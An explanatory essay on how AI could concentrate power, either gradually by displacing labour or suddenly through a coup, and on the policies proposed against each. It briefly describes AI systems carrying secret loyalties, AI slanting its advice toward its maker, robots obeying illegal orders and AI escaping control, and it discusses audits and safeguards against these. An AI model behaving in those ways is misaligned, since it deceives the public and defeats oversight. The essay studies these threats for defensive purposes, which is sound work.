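The labour share, meaning employees' share of American income, shows how hard it is to set a threshold for the slow signs. An alarm set to sound whenever the share was lower than five years earlier would have gone off in 31 of the 48 years from 1975 to 2022, all before generative AI could have been responsible. A stricter alarm, for a fall of more than four points within five years, would never have gone off since the series began in 1929. But if the share now fell by one point a year from its latest level,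 the stricter alarm wouldn't go off until 2029. No level of the labour share is known to make a government stop listening to voters, so there is no obvious way to choose between the two alarms.

Signs of a coup are hard to rely on for a different reason. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours observes, so even a good sign will often be a false alarm. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone is preparing a coup in one year out of every 1,000, and that a certain sign appears in 90% of those years and 2% of the others. The sign would be right only about 4% of the time it appeared. If AI made coups so much easier that someone was preparing one in one year out of 50, the same sign would be right almost half the time. Officials might therefore reasonably have ignored a sign in 2020 that they should investigate in 2030, even though the sign itself hasn't changed.

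A false alarm about a coup can also be fairly quick to investigate. An inspector can ask who approved a new command rule, read the order and have an answer within a week. Finding the cause of a fall in the labour share takes longer, and a government that responded to every fall with a heavy tax on capital could do real damage if the cause was trade.

Several slow signs together would be more convincing than any one of them, unless they shared an innocent cause. A recession, for example, can reduce hiring, wages and school budgets at once. A more telling combination would be a falling labour share and weak hiring during a boom, while the government collected record revenue and spent less of it on people who own little. The United States had parts of this in 2026. Employees' share was at a record low by one measure while the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according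 to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But workers still supplied most of the government's revenue, and voters had just defeated the AI industry several times.

The slow signs also depend on statisticians a government can fire. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak job figures. The bureau kept publishing, and a year later it reported the lowest labour share in its records.

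## Where could it be stopped, and would the same measures stop a coup?

Voters, courts and unions could act against gradual entrenchment at many points over many years, and if one law failed they could try another. But if AI was taking over people's work, people would have less to bargain with each year. If every worker in a country went on strike for a month, a government that got 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages would lose almost 7% of its revenue for the year. A government that got only 15% from those taxes would lose little more than 1%, and machines would keep most of the economy running.

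Drago and Laine therefore want to lengthen the period in which powerful organisations still need people. Political change takes time, and they expect the intelligence curse to be much worse if a society recognises the problem and loses its jobs in the same election cycle. Very slow change could also be dangerous because people might not notice it, but Drago and Laine expect AI to move too fast for that.

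There are fewer chances to stop a coup than to stop gradual entrenchment, and most of them come before AI is at work in armies and ministries. South Korea stopped one very late, after President Yoon had declared martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, it said legislators had been able to overturn martial law quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Robot soldiers might carry out such orders without hesitating. Davidson and colleagues argue that safeguards have to be in place by the time AI can give meaningful help with a coup. A rule about who commands robot soldiers would be useless if it came after a coup, whereas a capital tax could still do some good if it came five years late.

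### Making central control less tempting

Drago and Laine's programme has three parts, which they call avert, diffuse and democratise. "Avert" means preventing AI catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes control. They want this partly for its own sake and partly because they expect a government frightened by such a catastrophe to put all AI under one authority, which they consider the most likely trigger of the intelligence curse.

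Under this proposal, governments would pay for defences in advance, as the United States did for Covid vaccines. Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to check their customers, cities would monitor wastewater for new diseases, and AI would rewrite old, insecure software. Researchers would also work on making AI reliable and on containing unreliable AI.

Drago and Laine distrust central control even when the people in charge mean well. They cite Lenin's theory that the state would hold all power temporarily and then wither away. Stalin inherited that power and used it to impose some of the most draconian policies in history.

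But central control has advantages, some of which 80,000 Hours lists. A sole developer wouldn't have to cut corners on safety to beat its competitors, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help them make a biological weapon. If dangerous AI became widely available before defences were ready, it could cause a disaster that leads a government to take over. 80,000 Hours thinks regulation, international agreements and better safety research could reduce the risks of both concentrated power and catastrophe, so the world doesn't have to choose between them.

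### Keeping people useful for longer

"Diffuse" means spreading AI widely and building more tools that need a person to direct them. For example, a small business could adapt a cheap model to its own knowledge of local customers and keep control of its data. Price matters a great deal, because a company could replace an employee with a system that costs $20,000 a year, but few individuals could afford the same system to compete with the company. In the longer run, Drago and Laine imagine everyone having AI agents closely matched to their own judgement. People would own their agents' earnings, and AI could not own assets or sit on a company's board.

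They accept that this would only buy time. They argued in April 2025 that people had at least a few years, partly because the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, AI was almost seven years from reliably completing software tasks that take a person a month. The evaluator METR, which produced those figures, reported in November 2026 that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. Had that pace applied from the start, the same progress would have taken roughly three and a half years.

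The tools could also shorten the delay, because a tool that helps an accountant can collect examples of how accountants work. Even so, the delay could be valuable if people used it to pass laws and acquire a stake in the AI economy. Drago and Laine also point out that a state would have reason to invest in people even if only a small fraction of them remained useful, because it would need to find and train the talented ones.

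Governments could instead require employers to use people. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, reserving the work for licensed professionals. California's legislature passed a bill that would have required human involvement when employers used AI to discipline or fire workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. The main objection to a large programme of required jobs, illustrated by Laine's scenario, is that people who just approve whatever AI decides would have an income but little leverage, and would have strong reason to keep others out of those jobs. The programme would also make the country less productive than competitors without one.

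Requiring humans in certain jobs makes much more sense where their refusal would matter. A law could bar robots from using force inside the country until several human officers have approved the order. This would employ hardly anyone, but it would preserve a check that both a coup and gradual entrenchment could otherwise remove. Armies might reasonably object that human approval is too slow in a battle between drones, but that objection is much weaker for orders to clear a public square.

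### Governments that can keep up

The "democratise" part of the programme is meant to keep governments responsive to voters. Drago and Laine want campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws and a more competent civil service. They also want faster courts and legislatures, because a president with AI assistance could otherwise act long before anyone had time to object. AI might give politicians a much more detailed picture of what voters want than polls do, and help the public track which companies lobbied for a bill.

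The politicians who would have to reform campaign finance won their seats under the existing rules. A fast legislature could help an elected leader with a loyal majority to dismantle checks on their power, so it would be safer to speed up hearings and court cases than to remove stages of debate. A company that supplied the AI used to summarise voters' opinions could slant the summaries if it had an interest in the result, much as the council's AI favours Apex in Hadshar's story.

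### Taxing capital that can move

Trammell and Patel, who expect nearly all income to go to capital after full automation, want a steeply progressive tax on capital, ideally worldwide. They see a risk in taxing rich people's spending instead, because the rich could wait for a friendlier government to cut the tax. They also argue that only redistributing capital itself would spread the power that comes with owning it.

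Capital flight is the biggest practical problem. Owners can leave their existing factories where they are and build the next ones abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor then reinvests all returns in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the investor will have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about eight years. At 30%, it takes about a year and a half.

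Automation would also give owners more places to go, since a robot factory doesn't need skilled workers nearby. Trammell and Patel suggest that some owners might build in international waters or in space. Today's tax havens have small economies because they have few people, so larger countries can punish them at little cost to themselves. A haven full of robot factories might end up with a larger economy than the countries that wanted to punish it.

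Recent attempts at international tax cooperation aren't encouraging. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they operate. But in June 2025 the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed to exempt American-owned companies from the main rules after Congress threatened retaliatory taxes. A steep worldwide tax on wealth would be much harder to agree on and enforce.

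A country acting alone could tax land and minerals more heavily, because their owners can't move them. But natural resources earn only a small share of world income, and nobody would want to own land taxed at more than its rent. Trammell and Patel also favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than other capital taxes do. They also suggest making rich individuals spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must, so that the fortunes of the thriftiest couldn't outgrow everyone else's.

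### A public stake in AI companies

A government could own part of the AI companies instead of taxing their profits every year. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies as a one-time tax and put it in a public fund. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year by distributing 5% of its value. A commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought would harm people.

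The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). If a company later increased its share count, it would also have to give the government half of the new shares. Mollenkamp judged the bill unlikely to become law under the Republicans in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

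Trump has shown interest in public ownership, as PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reports. He said in June that the public could become partners in AI companies, according to 鲍's *美国版“AI全民红利”？* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The article also describes a South Korean official's proposal for a "citizen dividend" from AI profits. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes public stakes. He warned that government ownership would bring the state and the companies closer together and could lead to a system that monitors and scores every citizen.

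OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund too. Its April 2026 policy paper also suggests fast-response safety nets, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The Decoder reports that the paper recommends higher capital gains taxes for top earners and trials of a four-day week. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas early and exploratory. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder to insure them against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

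Whatever the companies' motives, public ownership would create a serious problem by giving voters and officials a financial reason to oppose safety rules that lower the companies' value. If the Sanders fund held $7 trillion of AI stock, a rule that cut the companies' value by 10% would cost the fund $700 billion, or about $2,000 for every American. Norway avoids some of this conflict because its oil fund invests only abroad, but an American fund would get most of its AI shares from companies that Washington regulates.

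The voting shares could also make a coup easier. The president would nominate all seven commissioners from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Both steps limit the president while Congress is independent. But in March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, whom the law was supposed to protect from dismissal without cause. A president who gained control of the Sanders commission could influence every large AI company in the country at once. A fund without votes would avoid this danger, but the public would then receive income without any say in how the companies used their AI.

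### Gifts from the owners

Some owners have offered to share their wealth. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund in October, subject to stockholders' approval. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of its November share sale, that stake would be worth $75 billion, or about $220 for every American. If the fund paid out 5% a year, each person would get about $11 a year.

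Anthropic's fund won't be a traditional foundation, so it won't have to spend 5% of its assets each year or disclose as much. It will be able to give money directly to people, which an ordinary charity often can't do. When Anthropic made the pledge, it hadn't said who would govern the fund or choose the recipients. It did rule out lobbying and political donations.

Elon Musk promised to give one SpaceX share to every child in America next year, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Gifts like this could help a lot of people if the companies keep growing. But the owners decide how much to give and to whom, so the gifts do little for people worried about depending on the owners' goodwill.

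### How wide ownership can narrow again

Citizens could own shares directly, without a government fund in between. Drago and Laine think spreading wealth before labour-replacing AI arrives is better than relying on redistribution afterwards. The United States has taken a small step in this direction, though not because of AI. A law passed in July 2025 puts $1,000 in an account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028. The account invests in American companies, and the child generally can't withdraw money before turning 18.

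At a return of 7% a year, a $1,000 grant to a child becomes about $3,400 in 18 years. At 30%, which is possible if robots make capital far more productive, it becomes about $112,000. But if everybody else's capital also grew by 30% a year, the child would own no larger a share of the country's capital than before. To change who holds power, the grants would have to be much larger or continue for much longer.

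Laine's fictional PROSPER Act shows how a law meant to spread ownership can end up concentrating it. Local officials decide who may hire out robots, so people with money and connections get most of the licences. A grant that goes automatically to every child would be harder to capture this way because officials would have no applicants to choose between.

People can also lose their stakes by selling them. In the early 1990s, Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many needed money and sold theirs cheaply, and a few businessmen later got some of the most valuable companies in rigged auctions. Drago and Laine cite Russia's rapid reforms as a warning about sudden economic change. A ban on selling AI shares would prevent people from losing them this way, but it would also prevent them from using that wealth to start a business. As a compromise, Trammell and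 Patel suggest that a country without other redistribution limit how fast people may spend the capital they and their heirs will have to live on.

### Payments that keep up

A cash payment is much simpler than a shareholding and would help immediately, but its value depends a lot on how the law sets the amount. Suppose average income is $80,000 and everyone gets $12,000 a year, which is 15% of the average. If average income grows by 10% a year for 20 years and the payment stays the same, it will fall to about 2% of the average. A law that fixed the payment at 15% of average income would prevent this without anyone having to campaign for an increase.

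Even a generous payment wouldn't restore people's leverage. But if everybody received it automatically, nearly all voters would share an interest in defending it, which matters as long as their votes still count.

### Promises made while people have leverage

Drago and Laine suggest that a constitution could require the government to meet everyone's basic needs, or to pay out part of a public fund each year. In the United States, an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 of the 50 states. That makes it hard to pass but also hard to repeal, so a guarantee adopted while workers still had leverage might remain in force after they lost it.

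Amendments can move quickly when the case is strong. In 1971 the states took just over three months to approve one that lowered the voting age to 18. An important part of the supporters' argument was that the government was drafting men for the Vietnam War before they were old enough to vote.

The exact wording of a constitutional protection matters too. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the state's oil fund but not the dividend residents receive from it. The governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, and the state's Supreme Court ruled the following year that he could. South Africa's constitution includes a right to housing. Irene Grootboom won a ruling in 2000 that the government's housing programme was inadequate, but she was still living in a shack when she died eight years later.

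A guarantee also needs somebody to enforce it. In an automated country, judges would depend on machines to carry out a ruling against the government, so the guarantee would be only as reliable as those machines are at following the law.

Trammell and Patel think citizens may be able to demand a say even if nobody needs their work, because they could still cause serious damage. They compare this to going to the gym once jobs no longer keep people fit, since a society can deliberately preserve something that work used to provide. But they don't explain what the political equivalent of a gym would be. Relying on the threat of damage also conflicts with Drago and Laine's plan, which would protect the world against the kind of damage individuals could do with AI. And a country where people kept their rights by threatening each other with disaster would be very dangerous to live in.

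### What would stop a coup

Davidson and colleagues recommend that independent teams audit AI systems for secret loyalties by examining the models, their training data and their training code. Such audits could also catch AI that slants its advice in its maker's favour, so they would help against gradual entrenchment too. They are most useful if they start before any company's AI is far ahead of the auditors' and if the auditors can use the company's strongest models.

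AI companies would also need security that works against their own executives. For example, nobody should be able to start a large training run alone or delete the record of one. But strict security can leave the best AI in the hands of a few insiders, which is another route to a coup. Davidson and colleagues would counter that risk by giving several independent groups access to the same abilities and by requiring companies to report how they use their computing power.

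Some of these measures are becoming law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It also covers models that a company uses only internally, which is where a plot would probably begin. But the law defines catastrophic risk in terms such as mass casualties, cyberattacks and AI that evades control, and doesn't specifically mention secret loyalties.

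For military AI, Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy from several suppliers and to make sure that no one person directs enough machines to stage a coup. Buying from several suppliers isn't enough by itself. Suppose a plotter has a 10% chance of corrupting any one supplier's machines. With a single supplier, the plotter has a 10% chance of controlling the whole robot army. With four independent suppliers, that chance falls to one in 10,000, but the chance of controlling at least a quarter of the army rises to 34%. Small forces have often succeeded in coups because others stood aside, so the rest of the machines would have to be ready to resist.

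Rules that require several people to authorise an order have a similar weakness. Five signatures offer little protection if the president appoints all five signatories and can dismiss them. The rule would be safer if some of them answered to the legislature or the courts.

The most important measure may be to train AI to put the law above any leader. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which an army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, and in a crisis the robots follow an illegal order. A clear priority would remove that ambiguity, but somebody would still have to decide what the law required during an emergency, when courts are slow and a president can easily find a sympathetic lawyer.

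Law-abiding AI could also enforce a constitutional guarantee even if the government wanted to ignore it. But gradual entrenchment is legal by definition, so the same AI would protect an elite's property and carry out any unfair laws the elite had paid for. It would help the public only if good laws were in place or voters could still change bad ones.

A leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove all these safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this but note that some are beyond any one person's power to remove, such as contract terms that the AI supplier enforces technically. Safeguards might also prevent easy opportunities that tempt a leader to consider a coup.

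### Which measures help with both?

| Measure | Gradual entrenchment | Sudden seizure | Main objection or trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences against AI-assisted attacks | Help indirectly | Help indirectly | May come too late |
| Cheap, widely available AI | Helps | Helps | Makes misuse easier and may push down wages |
| Faster courts and legislatures | Help | Help if they are independent | Bad laws could pass faster too |
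| Human approval for force used at home | Helps | Helps | Slows decisions |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Help to find slanted advice | Help | Auditors may have weaker AI than the company |
| AI that puts the law above leaders | Protects good laws and unfair ones | Helps | Somebody has to interpret the law in a crisis |
| Several suppliers for military AI | Help a little | Help if the other machines would resist | More suppliers for a plotter to corrupt |
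| Security against a company's own executives | Little effect | Helps | Can limit access to a few insiders |
| Global tax on capital | Helps | Little effect | Owners can invest elsewhere |
| Shares that citizens can't sell | Help if large enough | Little effect | People can't use the money freely |
| Cash payments | Relieve hardship without restoring leverage | Little effect | Governments can cut them |
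| Required jobs in companies | Provide income but little leverage | Little effect | Protect people who already have jobs |
| Constitutional guarantees | Help if courts can enforce them | Little effect | Hard to pass |
| Public fund with voting shares | Spreads income but makes the state depend on AI | Could make it easier | A president might control the votes |
| One national AI project | Makes it more likely | Makes it easier | May reduce misuse and reckless competition |

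Government oversight of AI companies is hard to place in the table because its effect depends on who does the overseeing. 80,000 Hours warns that oversight could make seizing power harder for a company but easier for officials. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the executive and the legislature each to have their own technical experts, so that Congress, for example, wouldn't have to rely on the president's account of what a model can do.

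### Who would agree to them?

Coup safeguards should be easier to agree on than redistribution, at least for now. Davidson and colleagues point out that even very powerful people can't be sure who will be able to seize control later. A company founder might lose everything to a president, and a president to a founder or a general, so all of them have reason to support rules that bind everyone. That reason would weaken if one of them gained a clear lead. 80,000 Hours worries that publicising the danger might give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power.

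A tax on AI capital doesn't have the same appeal to powerful people, because the owners of that capital already know they would pay it.
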